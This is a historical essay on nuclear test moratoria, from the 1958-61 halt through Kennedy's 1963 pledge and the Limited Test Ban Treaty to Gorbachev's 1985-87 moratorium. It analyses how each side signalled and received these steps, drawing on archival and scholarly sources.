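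Eisenhower had also approved a few secret experiments for that January, each designed to release less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. They may have been safety checks or research into how a country might muffle an underground test. McDonnell thinks they violated at least the spirit of the halt.

France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The tests were of little use to the superpowers' weapons designers, but because France belonged to NATO, Soviet officials could claim that the Western alliance was testing while the Soviet Union was not.

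The best chance of a treaty came that spring. The United States proposed to ban all atmospheric tests and any underground tests that produced tremors above magnitude 4.75, roughly the level above which it trusted the instruments. Khrushchev accepted the outline if both sides would also refrain from smaller tests for four or five years, without inspection, but Eisenhower would agree to only two years. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the negotiations made little progress until after the presidential election.

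John Kennedy inherited both the halt and officials who wanted to end it. Two days after his election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission gave a speech on the need for an early return to underground testing. Fear of Soviet cheating weakened the moratorium more than any evidence of it did. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged secret Soviet tests unlikely, because exposure would do Moscow too much political damage. A month later Robert Komer, on the White House staff, put the military case for testing almost entirely in terms of what the Soviets might do undetected. The longer a halt went on without inspections, the more a suspicious official could imagine his side losing by it, even if the other side's behavior had not changed.

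At his summit with Kennedy in Vienna in June, Khrushchev renewed his threats over West Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy later told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the negotiations "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". In July his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended that the United States begin preparing to test.

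### September 1961

Moscow was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August and set off the first explosion on 1 September. Over about nine weeks it carried out nearly 60 tests, most of them in the atmosphere. One of them, on 30 October, released about 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion.

Nobody could have prepared such a series in two days. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, then a leading Soviet weapons designer, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. By his account, the decision came at least seven weeks before the announcement and shortly after Vienna. Kennedy later spoke of many months of secret preparation. The two accounts are compatible, because the laboratories on both sides had kept designing weapons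 since 1958 and could have had devices ready long before anyone ordered the tests.

The United States answered on 15 September with underground tests in Nevada. McDonnell notes that the designers learned little from these, since the laboratories had assembled the series in a hurry and without enough instruments. Atmospheric testing took longer to resume. Kennedy announced it in March 1962, and a series of about three dozen tests began over the Pacific on 25 April. The Soviet Union also conducted another large series that year, and the world total for 1962 came to 178 tests, more than in any other year.

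### The charge of deception

Kennedy told the country in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had broken its moratorium after secretly preparing to test while the West negotiated in good faith. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. A generation later, Reagan's advisers remembered 1961 similarly when they dismissed Gorbachev's halt to testing.

Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 makes the charge harder to sustain. The United States had let its commitment expire 20 months before the Soviet tests and had declared itself free to resume testing. The only standard it still accepted was advance notice, and the Soviet Union gave two days' notice. Neither government had promised not to prepare for tests. McNamara had recommended preparations a month before the Soviet announcement, and the American position would have allowed them in 1960.

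The Soviet Union did break its own pledge of August 1959, though how clearly it did so depends on the condition attached. In Time's version, a test by any other country released the Soviet Union from the pledge, and France had tested. McDonnell describes the pledge as lasting while the United States and Britain refrained from testing, which both had done apart from the tiny American experiments. The complaint about good faith also has some merit, since Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva while the test crews prepared. By that summer, however, Kennedy was treating the same talks as a contest over who would be blamed.

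The lesson Khrushchev drew is harder to document than Kennedy's. He had seen the United States refrain from testing for nearly three years with no inspectors on Soviet soil. He then resumed testing and accepted the condemnation because Berlin and new weapons mattered more to him. The intelligence estimate of April 1961 was about secret tests, which the fear of exposure may well have deterred, so it was no help in predicting what a government willing to test openly would do.

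Kennedy's remedy, inspection, had a similar gap. Inspectors in the Soviet Union might have caught a hidden underground test, but Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and every seismic station in the northern hemisphere could confirm that it had. The United States lost out because it was not ready to resume its own tests. A government can guard against that during a halt by keeping its laboratories staffed and its test sites in working order.

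## Kennedy's 1963 pledge and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

In March 1962 Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection, but fifteen months later he offered a limited one. In *American University Commencement*, an address in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and added, "We will not be the first to resume." The offer barely conflicted with his earlier promise, because atmospheric tests can be detected without inspectors.

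The pledge was narrower than some later accounts suggest. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes it as a pledge that the United States would stop testing its nuclear weapons until a treaty could be reached. Kennedy pledged to stop only atmospheric tests, and the United States continued testing underground throughout the year. He would also have been free to resume atmospheric testing if any other state, including France, had tested in the atmosphere.

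Kennedy announced the pledge alongside an agreement with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to hold talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. He said the pledge was meant to show "good faith" and was no substitute for a binding treaty.

Most of the address concerned attitudes. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their view of the Soviet Union, recalled that at least 20 million of its people had died in the Second World War, and described a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other", an idea close to Osgood's own. But Kennedy blamed world tension mainly on the Communist drive to impose a system on others, and he did not ask anyone to trust Moscow. He argued that even the most hostile nations would keep treaty obligations, but only those that served their own interest.

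### What the pledge cost

The pledge required very little military sacrifice in 1963. The United States had finished its Pacific test series in November 1962, and the Soviet Union had held its last test of the year on 25 December. By the standard tallies, the United States conducted 96 tests in 1962 and the Soviet Union 79, so designers on both sides had plenty of data to study.

Washington also kept the means to resume testing. A State Department list of documents from June 1963 includes decisions from a meeting on test preparations held eight days after the address. The decisions covered overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at Johnston Island, a Pacific base for the 1962 series. In the threshold model, a government that meant to cheat could have made this pledge almost as easily as an honest government.

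Kennedy took more of a risk at home. The Columbus Dispatch called the address an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s Strategy of Peace Speech*, and he would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. But two weeks before the address, 34 senators had sponsored a resolution in favour of a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water.

### The exchange of steps

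Over the next ten months the two governments took a series of conciliatory steps, some jointly. Several had begun before the address or had other obvious causes.

| Date | Step | Background |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Soviet newspapers print Kennedy's address in full, and Moscow stops jamming the Voice of America | Moscow had jammed the station for most of the time since 1948 |
| 15 June | Khrushchev says he has halted production of strategic bombers | Missiles were already replacing bombers |
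| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline | Washington proposed it in 1962, and Moscow accepted the idea in April 1963 |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | The three leaders had agreed to talks before the address |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of surplus wheat to the Soviet Union | The Soviet harvest had failed |
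| 17 October | The UN General Assembly calls on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit | Neither power had deployed any there |
| 20 April 1964 | President Johnson and Khrushchev announce cuts in planned production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads | American production exceeded military needs |

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the best-known attempt to explain this sequence, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated it as a trial of the theory that conciliatory gestures can reduce tension and so open the way to agreements. He counted as Soviet responses the publicity for the address, the bomber announcement, the agreement on the hotline and the Soviet Union's own restraint from atmospheric testing. He also included an exchange at the United Nations in which, by his account, Moscow dropped an objection to sending observers to Yemen and Washington reciprocated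 by dropping its objection to the credentials of Hungary's delegation.

Etzioni knew that many of these steps required little sacrifice. He noted that the Soviet bombers were probably due for retirement anyway and that Moscow offered no way to verify the halt. He argued that a gesture can still work if it changes how each side interprets the other. Clinton St. Quarterly similarly argues that neither side gave up anything that would have closed off its future options.

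### Which steps were responses

The two moves at the United Nations do not fit the pattern Etzioni saw in them. Washington dropped its objection to Hungary on 5 June, five days before Kennedy spoke and six days before the Soviet move on Yemen, so the American step cannot have been a response to the Soviet one. The Press' *Hungary at U.N* (1963), a news-agency report in a New Zealand newspaper, says that the American delegate cited Hungary's amnesty for people imprisoned after the 1956 uprising.

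Moscow withdrew its objection to the UN observer mission to Yemen after only a few days. The newspaper report *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping* explains that Moscow had suddenly demanded that the Security Council review the mission first. The Council met and authorised the observers on 11 June, which gave Moscow the review it wanted. According to The Press' *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963), the Soviet delegate explained that Egypt and Yemen both favoured the mission. Money was also less of an obstacle because Egypt and Saudi Arabia had agreed to pay for the first two months, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 179 (1963)*. Moscow may have softened its tone because of Kennedy's address on 10 June, but it had enough other reasons to give way.

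The Soviet test halt is more important to Etzioni's case, but the evidence that it was a response to Kennedy's pledge is also weak. Bunn says that the Soviets paused their tests too, without formally announcing it. By the standard tallies, however, they had not tested since December, so by 10 June their pause had already lasted more than five months. Bunn gives no evidence that Moscow had planned atmospheric tests for that summer and called them off, which would be needed to count the pause as reciprocation.

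American officials were not sure that Soviet testing had stopped. On 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The standard tallies list no Soviet test there in 1963.

Kennedy's own speech shows that two of the larger steps were under way before the pledge. He mentioned the "proposed arrangement" for a direct line to Moscow and announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to test-ban talks. The pledge therefore did not bring about the talks, though it may have helped them succeed.

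The printing of the address and the end of jamming are the most likely to have been responses to it, because both concerned the address itself and followed it closely. Bunn reports that the Soviet authorities switched off their jamming transmitters so that people could hear it on the Voice of America. Letting citizens read an American president's case for peace was a modest but real concession for a government that controlled its press. It was not wholly spontaneous, however, since Kennedy's team had informally consulted the Soviets beforehand.

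The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 26 July Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, that the address was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when a compliment could do him no harm. He was also praising the whole address, including its tone and its account of Soviet suffering. His remark doesn't show that he cared much about the test pledge.

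### Why Moscow was ready to agree

Kriesberg writes that Khrushchev had privately signalled his interest in an agreement and in an American move to start it. One of the go-betweens was Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev in April 1963. Khrushchev told Cousins that he felt misled over inspections. He believed that American negotiators had hinted that three a year would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues to offer that number, but Washington then asked for more. Cousins reported this to Kennedy and urged him to make a dramatic peace speech.

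On this evidence, the address was partly a response to a Soviet request, which reverses the usual story. Kennedy learned from a private exchange what sort of gesture would be useful, and Khrushchev knew something about the gesture in advance. Kennedy announced his step publicly, as Osgood wanted, but only after private contacts of the kind Bidgood and Revill recommend.

Macmillan also pressed for a treaty. He wrote to Kennedy at length in March, and in April the two men sent Khrushchev a joint letter offering to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev grumbled but agreed, and his final acceptance arrived just before the address. Britain could not force either superpower to compromise, but Macmillan kept the talks going that spring, when the American and Soviet governments were both pessimistic.

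The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made agreement more attractive to both sides. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout probably could not have produced the treaty without the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's need to relieve the Soviet economy of the cost of the arms race. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev, Weil (2011) concludes that leaders are most likely to change their beliefs after a formative event of this kind. Weil tests that explanation against others, including the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics.

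The crisis does not fully explain the agreement. According to the diplomat James Goodby, Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to seek a comprehensive ban, well before the crisis. The crisis also cannot easily account for the timing of the agreement, because talks stalled for months afterward. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente*, object more broadly to explanations that look only at the two superpowers. They attribute the relaxation of tensions in 1963 to a wider demand for reform from restless allies and dissenting citizens, as well as from governments that feared nuclear war.

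The Soviet Union's split with China better explains why the treaty was agreed in the summer of 1963. Chinese and Soviet delegations met in Moscow from 5 to 20 July to discuss their growing ideological dispute, and failed to settle it. The test-ban talks opened in the same city on 15 July and finished on 25 July. Khrushchev no longer had to protect an alliance with China by refusing to deal with Washington. Kriesberg argues that the break made it easier for the Soviets to sign, and that they could use a treaty to put pressure on Beijing and appeal to the developing world.

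Kennedy was also worried about China, which was close to its first nuclear test. Wang (2020) argues that Washington pursued the ban mainly to use the Soviet Union's quarrel with Beijing against the Chinese nuclear programme. In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit that programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The ban did not stop China, which refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

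The effect of the address is hard to isolate because so many other causes favored the same outcome. Kriesberg warns that such events may be overdetermined, meaning that some of the causes would have sufficed without the others. His comparisons with other cases provide a partial check. The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the superpower agreements of 1972 came about without a grand opening gesture, while a Soviet troop reduction in East Germany in 1979 failed to win the response Moscow wanted. So a gesture is neither necessary nor sufficient. Kriesberg nonetheless thinks that Kennedy's address helped greatly, because it gave leaders who already shared some interests a way to act on them.

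The best evidence for that view is Khrushchev's offer, made in East Berlin on 2 July, to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also dropped his demand for a simultaneous halt to underground tests. The United States and Britain had proposed this partial ban in August 1962, and Soviet negotiators had rejected it. Kennedy's address came three weeks before the offer, but the missile crisis, the deadlock over inspections and the worsening dispute with China also came between the rejection and the offer. It is reasonable to think the address made the concession easier, but there is no good evidence that Khrushchev would have withheld it otherwise.

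### Whether Kennedy was following Osgood

Kennedy's address closely matches several of GRIT's rules. He declared a change of policy, publicly announced a limited step and avoided threats. Bunn writes that the initiative "drew on the ideas" of Osgood. His earlier Belfer Center post, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), goes further and says, without citing a source, that Kennedy was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

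The archival evidence is much thinner. Bidgood found two entries for the book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one of which describes a copy sent by a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan. The White House received a great many books from the public, and an entry in a mail file doesn't show that the president or his staff opened this one. Osgood did not become an adviser to the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1964.

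There is also testimony against the connection. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the address. The report is second-hand, and Bundy may have forgotten a memo after 20 years. But he attended most of the relevant discussions, and his account fits the documented role of Cousins and Macmillan.

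The pledge also lacked the persistence that GRIT requires, since it would lapse as soon as anyone tested in the atmosphere. Kennedy's staff could have known Osgood's ideas but probably reached similar ones independently. The pledge can still help test the theory, since a strategy can work for people who have never heard of it. But the test is only partial, because GRIT called for many steps and this was a single conditional pledge.

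### Why the exchange slowed

Etzioni thought that Washington ended the experiment in the autumn because it was going too well. In his account, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the administration feared that Western hopes were getting out of hand, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to make its own proposals, and each one threatened Washington's control of the process by forcing it either to reciprocate or to damage the new mood.

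The allies had reason to object, because several of Khrushchev's proposals concerned forces in Germany and the West German government feared any arrangement that might confirm the country's division. Wenger and Suri write that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had earlier demanded assurances of clear Western nuclear superiority and would not settle for a balance. A step that reassures a rival can alarm an ally for the same reason, and Osgood's rules barely cover this problem.

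Etzioni gives too little weight to Soviet behaviour, though. In October and November Soviet troops held up American convoys on the road to West Berlin, and the security police arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a visiting Yale professor, on a false charge of spying. Kennedy was also slow to act where he had little to lose. According to the Miller Center's list of his White House recordings, his National Security Council met on 30 September and 1 October to discuss selling wheat to the Soviet Union. Kennedy, the man most closely identified with the policy, was assassinated on 22 November.

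The exchange did not stop completely, however. Bunn points out in a 2013 post that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under Johnson. In January 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut its output of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he announced a further cut in uranium output, while Khrushchev said he would stop building two plutonium reactors and reduce uranium production over several years. Bunn adds that both sides trimmed military budgets and withdrew a few troops from Central Europe.

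These cuts are close to what Osgood proposed. The governments consulted informally beforehand, but they did not negotiate the cuts in detail and had no means of verifying them. Khrushchev described the approach as "a policy of reciprocal example". The American cuts came in an election year, which weakens one of Etzioni's explanations for the autumn slowdown. But Johnson gave up material the military did not need, and Washington could not be sure how much Khrushchev had given up because nobody inspected the Soviet plants.

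### The exemption for underground tests

The treaty the three powers signed in Moscow on 5 August banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The treaty took effect on 10 October.

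Kennedy had announced talks on a comprehensive test ban, and inspection was the main obstacle to it. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The negotiators could avoid this dispute by leaving out underground tests, because each side could use its own equipment to monitor tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

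In the threshold model, quick detection reduces L, the rival's loss if its partner cheats, because a government that soon discovers an atmospheric test can resume its own before it falls far behind. With G still at 2, a drop in L from 6 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.2. At that level, two governments can join a ban even if each thinks the other is probably insincere, provided that both would gain from it. This may be the main reason the partial ban succeeded where the comprehensive one failed, in which case Kennedy's signal explains less of the outcome.

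The exemption for underground tests suited the United States better than the Soviet Union. By the end of 1962 the United States had carried out more than 80 of them, and the Soviet Union only two. McNamara told the Senate that forcing Soviet designers underground, where tests were harder and more expensive, would prolong the American lead. The treaty therefore required a larger adjustment from Moscow than Kennedy's pledge had required from Washington. Khrushchev may have accepted this because Soviet designers had just finished testing very large bombs in the atmosphere, and because a partial ban would not bring inspectors into the country.

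### Cleaner air and continued testing

Critics charge that the treaty made testing respectable. One critic, quoted beside Clinton St. Quarterly's article, said that the ban had "a hole in it" and that its ultimate effect was "the legitimization of the testing". Soviet negotiators made a similar argument in 1962 when they rejected the partial ban.

The test counts support part of the charge. The world total fell from 178 in 1962 to 50 in 1963, but 1962 was an exceptional year, and the total rose to 60 in 1964. The three original parties had conducted 544 tests by the end of 1962. They conducted another 1,246, about 70% of their combined total, before they stopped in the early 1990s. American testing averaged about 24 a year from 1963 to 1992, almost exactly the rate from 1951 to 1958. The Soviet average rose from about 10 a year in the 1950s to nearly 18 after 1963.

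The treaty did very little to restrain the arms race. Underground testing allowed designers to keep developing new warheads, and the limit on the size of these tests was loose enough for the United States to explode a device of about 5 megatons beneath an Alaskan island in 1971.

The treaty did far more for public health. The three parties never again tested in the atmosphere. France and China did not join the treaty and carried out about 70 more atmospheric tests, the last in China in 1980, but these added much less fallout than the superpowers' tests had. By United Nations estimates, the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than 90% by the end of the century.

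That success weakened the campaign for a full ban. Fallout had made testing a concern for parents and doctors as well as strategists, and public protest faded once the explosions moved underground. The bargain over ratification hindered a full ban more directly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed to support the treaty only if the government kept up a vigorous underground programme, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its detection equipment. Kennedy accepted these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The conditions corrected the weakness that the Soviet resumption had exposed in 1961, but they also committed Washington to continued testing.

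Whether the treaty prolonged testing depends on what would have happened without it. The critics' case is strongest if continued protest would soon have forced a comprehensive ban. In 1963 that seems unlikely, because the two sides still disagreed about inspections and the Joint Chiefs would have opposed a ban that ended underground tests. It is more likely that testing would have continued both above and below ground, and that Kennedy's pledge would have lasted only until another country tested in the atmosphere.

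## Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium, 1985 to 1987

After 1963 the superpowers kept testing underground, and for 22 years neither declared another halt. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same cap to single blasts for civil purposes such as digging canals. The US Senate had approved neither treaty by 1985, and the Reagan administration had decided in 1982 not to resume talks on a complete ban.

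Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, tried to reopen the question of a test ban by halting Soviet tests first. The Soviet Union set off no nuclear explosions of any kind for nearly 19 months, but the United States never joined the moratorium. American officials recorded many of their reasons at the time, which makes it possible to examine quite closely why they refused.

### The halt and its extensions

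Moscow suggested a test moratorium in the spring of 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought an unsigned telegram to the Center for Defense Information, a private American group that had proposed a moratorium. Moscow was ready to stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, but the telegram's wording left unclear whether Moscow would stop alone.

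Gorbachev raised the subject with Reagan on 10 June in a long private letter, mainly about American plans for missile defence in space. In one paragraph he suggested bringing the two treaties into force, resuming talks with Britain on a full ban, and starting a joint moratorium as soon as possible. He gave no warning in the letter that the Soviet Union might stop testing first. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, Shultz remarked that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

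Gorbachev told Reagan of that decision in a letter dated 28 July and announced it publicly the next day. The Soviet mission in New York then asked for his statement to be sent to every member state (United Nations, *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, 1985).

| Date | Step | How long the halt was to last |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | Gorbachev publicly announces a halt from 6 August | Until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stopped too |
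| 15 January 1986 | He extends it as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Until 31 March |
| 13 March 1986 | He extends it in reply to the leaders of six non-nuclear countries | Until the next American test after 31 March |
| 14 May 1986 | He extends it in a televised speech on the Chernobyl accident | Until 6 August |
| 18 August 1986 | He extends it in another televised speech | Until 1 January 1987 |
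| 18 December 1986 | The Soviet government announces that the halt will end | Until the first American test of 1987 |
| 3 February 1987 | The United States tests in Nevada | The Soviet Union tests on 26 February |

Gorbachev kept setting deadlines and letting them pass. In March 1986 he warned that the extra time he had given Washington was "running out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. The United States tested on 10 April, which met his condition for resuming Soviet tests, and Moscow declared itself free to do so. Two weeks later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and Gorbachev extended the moratorium instead. An essay in Boston Review argues that the accident led Soviet leaders to see nuclear disarmament as a moral duty, regardless of its political uses.

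The renewals made the moratorium look more serious, but they also suggested that it would continue whatever Washington did. When the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, a White House spokesman said the decision was "their business".

### Counting the American tests

Sources disagree slightly about how often the United States tested during the halt. In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, Soviet officials put the number at 23. Ten days later the Soviet government publicly claimed 24, including four that Washington had not announced. Bidgood and Revill, who rely on the US Energy Department's later list, give the number as "more than 20".

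The two Soviet figures are consistent if the second includes a US test in Nevada on 13 December, between the two dates. Bidgood and Revill's phrase is loose enough to cover both. An exact total also depends on whether it includes British tests, which took place at the same site, and the American test that ended the halt in February. Outsiders could not get an exact total by adding up Washington's announcements, because the Energy Department kept some small tests secret until the 1990s.

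The difference of one does not affect the argument, because by any of these counts the United States tested more than once a month while the Soviet Union did not test at all.

### Washington's reasons for refusing

American officials gave several reasons at once, and the documents support some of them better than others.

The oldest reason for refusing a moratorium was that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. Bidgood and Revill report that Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, later recalled that many of his colleagues were determined "never to be taken in again". In a statement of 19 December 1985, the White House repeated the charge that Moscow had broken a moratorium "a quarter of a century ago" (Reagan Library, 1985). The officials probably believed the charge, despite its weaknesses. But it was a poor reason for refusing every halt, because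 in 1985 the United States had trained crews and a working test site, and could have kept both ready for a quick restart.

Distrust also led to doubts about verification, and Gorbachev made concessions on this. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he suggested in November 1985 that a ban might include some international checking. On 5 December he offered Reagan on-site inspection if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that this offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to talk about a ban, because Moscow had resisted inspection of its most sensitive military sites for 25 years. By March Gorbachev was proposing that observers from both sides visit the scene of any suspicious tremor. American officials wanted regular checks instead, and wanted to calibrate their instruments to the rock at Soviet test sites.

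These were real technical differences, and negotiators could have worked on them. But Time also reported that Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if the negotiators succeeded, and that instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect most underground tests.

A third objection was that the Soviet Union had already finished its tests when the moratorium began. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, made the same complaint about that year's Soviet programme.

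The test counts only partly support this objection. By the standard tallies, the Soviet Union carried out 10 tests in 1985 before it stopped, compared with 27 in all of 1984, so its rate for the year was not unusually high. Several of the ten came in June and July, which could have looked like a rush. The objection weakened as the halt went on, since a burst of tests beforehand could hardly explain a year and a half without testing.

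Reagan also argued that the United States had to catch up. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported in August 1985 that he would accept a permanent ban once Washington could match Moscow militarily, though a spokesman quickly added that he was proposing nothing new. Seven months into the halt, he said it "wouldn't be fair" for the United States to stop before it had carried out comparable tests of its own modernised weapons.

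The American and Soviet modernisation cycles were out of step. Bidgood and Revill describe an American programme, begun in 1981, that included the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet programme had started in the late 1970s and had slowed by 1985. A joint halt would therefore have come at a worse time for the United States than for the Soviet Union, even if Gorbachev had not chosen the date for that reason.

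### Publicity on both sides

Officials also resented the way Gorbachev made his offer. He told the public and the president at practically the same time, which Matlock considered typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, used the phrase "grandstand call" in a memorandum to Reagan. A draft letter from Reagan to Gorbachev, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), expresses "regret and some surprise" at the announcement and says it seemed better suited to propaganda than to serious negotiation. The same suspicion appears in talking points for Reagan's private meeting with the writer Suzanne Massie that September, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* (1985), which describe the Soviets as more interested in "propaganda games" than in negotiation.

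Washington, however, was trying to win over the same audience. *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that by 18 July the State Department was already preparing to invite Soviet experts to the American test site. When Gorbachev's letter arrived, officials rushed out the invitation to present it as a counter to what they called the Soviet "ploy". The White House gave it to reporters shortly before Gorbachev's own announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction, so each government now saw the other's offer as a publicity stunt.

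Each offer had some substance. Soviet experts could bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure the yield of an American test. That would have helped verify the 150-kiloton limit, but it would not have stopped any tests, and the Soviets would have had to observe the testing that Gorbachev wanted to end.

The August drafts suggest that some American officials were ready to go further. Reagan's draft letter proposed that each leader name a representative to explore the question in private. A draft letter from Shultz to the Soviet foreign minister offered talks on a limit well below 150 kilotons, after successful exchanges of visits to test sites. The drafts do not prove that Reagan would have approved such an offer, and nothing in the file shows that either letter was sent in that form. But they do indicate that the way Gorbachev announced the halt had not ruled out all negotiation.

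### Missile defence and the need to test

Some of the American tests helped develop weapons that did not yet exist. In 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that critics called Star Wars. One proposed SDI weapon would channel the energy of a nuclear explosion into X-ray beams to destroy missiles in flight. The United States tested a device for this weapon, code-named Goldstone, on 28 December 1985, a little over three weeks after Gorbachev had offered inspection.

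In August 1986 American officials told reporters that they wanted to continue some tests for missile defence (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). Some suspected that Gorbachev had designed the moratorium to obstruct the missile defence programme, and they were at least partly right about Soviet hopes. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, written to prepare for the October 1986 Reykjavik summit, on how limits on testing could constrain American work on beam weapons and weapons in space.

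This sort of suspicion differs from a fear of cheating. Even if Gorbachev had kept every promise, a joint halt would have stopped tests that Reagan wanted. Neither inspection nor better evidence of Soviet good faith would have changed that.

Reagan's formal decision went further, because its case for testing did not depend on any particular weapon. *National Security Decision Directive Number 203* (1985), or NSDD 203, dated 23 December, set out his reply to Gorbachev's offer of inspection. As long as the United States and its allies had to rely on nuclear weapons for their security, he wrote, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". He agreed that experts should meet and that the Americans could discuss both sides' proposals, but the American aim would be to find ways of verifying the treaties of 1974 and 1976.

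The public statement of 19 December took much the same position. It called a comprehensive ban a long-term objective and attached five conditions:

- deep and verifiable cuts in arms
- much better means of verification
- wider measures to build confidence
- a better balance of conventional forces
- a world in which nuclear deterrence was no longer so essential

Gorbachev's offer of inspection addressed only the second of these.

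NSDD 203 deserves more weight than the remarks to reporters because it was a secret instruction to the officials who had to carry it out, so Reagan had little reason to posture in it. It also reaffirmed a policy he had first set in NSDD 51 in 1982. That policy predated both the Soviet tests of July 1985 and Gorbachev's television appearances, so neither can explain it.

### What a better signal could have changed

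If Gorbachev had approached Reagan privately some weeks ahead, offered inspection from the start and stopped testing in the middle of a Soviet series, the complaints about publicity and timing would have disappeared, and the memory of 1961 would have counted for less. But the laboratories would still have wanted to test the X-ray laser, and NSDD 203 would still have required testing to continue. In the threshold model, such a signal could have raised p, the American estimate of Soviet sincerity, but G, the gain from joining, was negative.

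Reagan's reaction to a much larger Soviet proposal supports this reading. When Gorbachev offered in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, several advisers called it propaganda. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought its purpose was to kill SDI. Reagan disagreed with those who wanted to label it a stunt, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). He wrote in his diary that the United States should say it shared the overall goals and wanted to work out the details.

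Within six months of the first Soviet announcement, Reagan was willing to accept that Gorbachev's most ambitious offer might be sincere, but he still refused to stop testing. In March 1986 he again offered to let Soviet experts watch a test, and the White House repeated that a moratorium was not in American interests (Reagan Library, 1986). His position was consistent, since he hoped to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually and thought the United States had to test them until then.

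Under the directive, trust might still have mattered indirectly. If Soviet behaviour had convinced Washington that it no longer needed to rely on nuclear weapons, the stated reason for testing would have lapsed. But a test halt was much too small a step to bring about that change by itself, because it left every Soviet missile in place and did not reduce the conventional forces that NATO used nuclear weapons to deter.

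Gorbachev could also try to make refusal politically damaging, as the Soviet halt of 1958 had done. Time's *Disarming Tiff* reported in August 1985 that people in the United States and abroad were still questioning Washington's brisk refusal, weeks after officials had hoped the issue would fade. But underground tests frightened fewer people than atmospheric ones had, and some allied leaders wanted the United States to keep its nuclear weapons. American envoys who consulted allies about Gorbachev's abolition plan reported mostly negative views, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, strongly opposed it. Britain was itself testing in Nevada. Reagan therefore had less reason than Dulles in 1958 to fear that the United States would lose its allies by testing.

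### What Moscow thought it had gained

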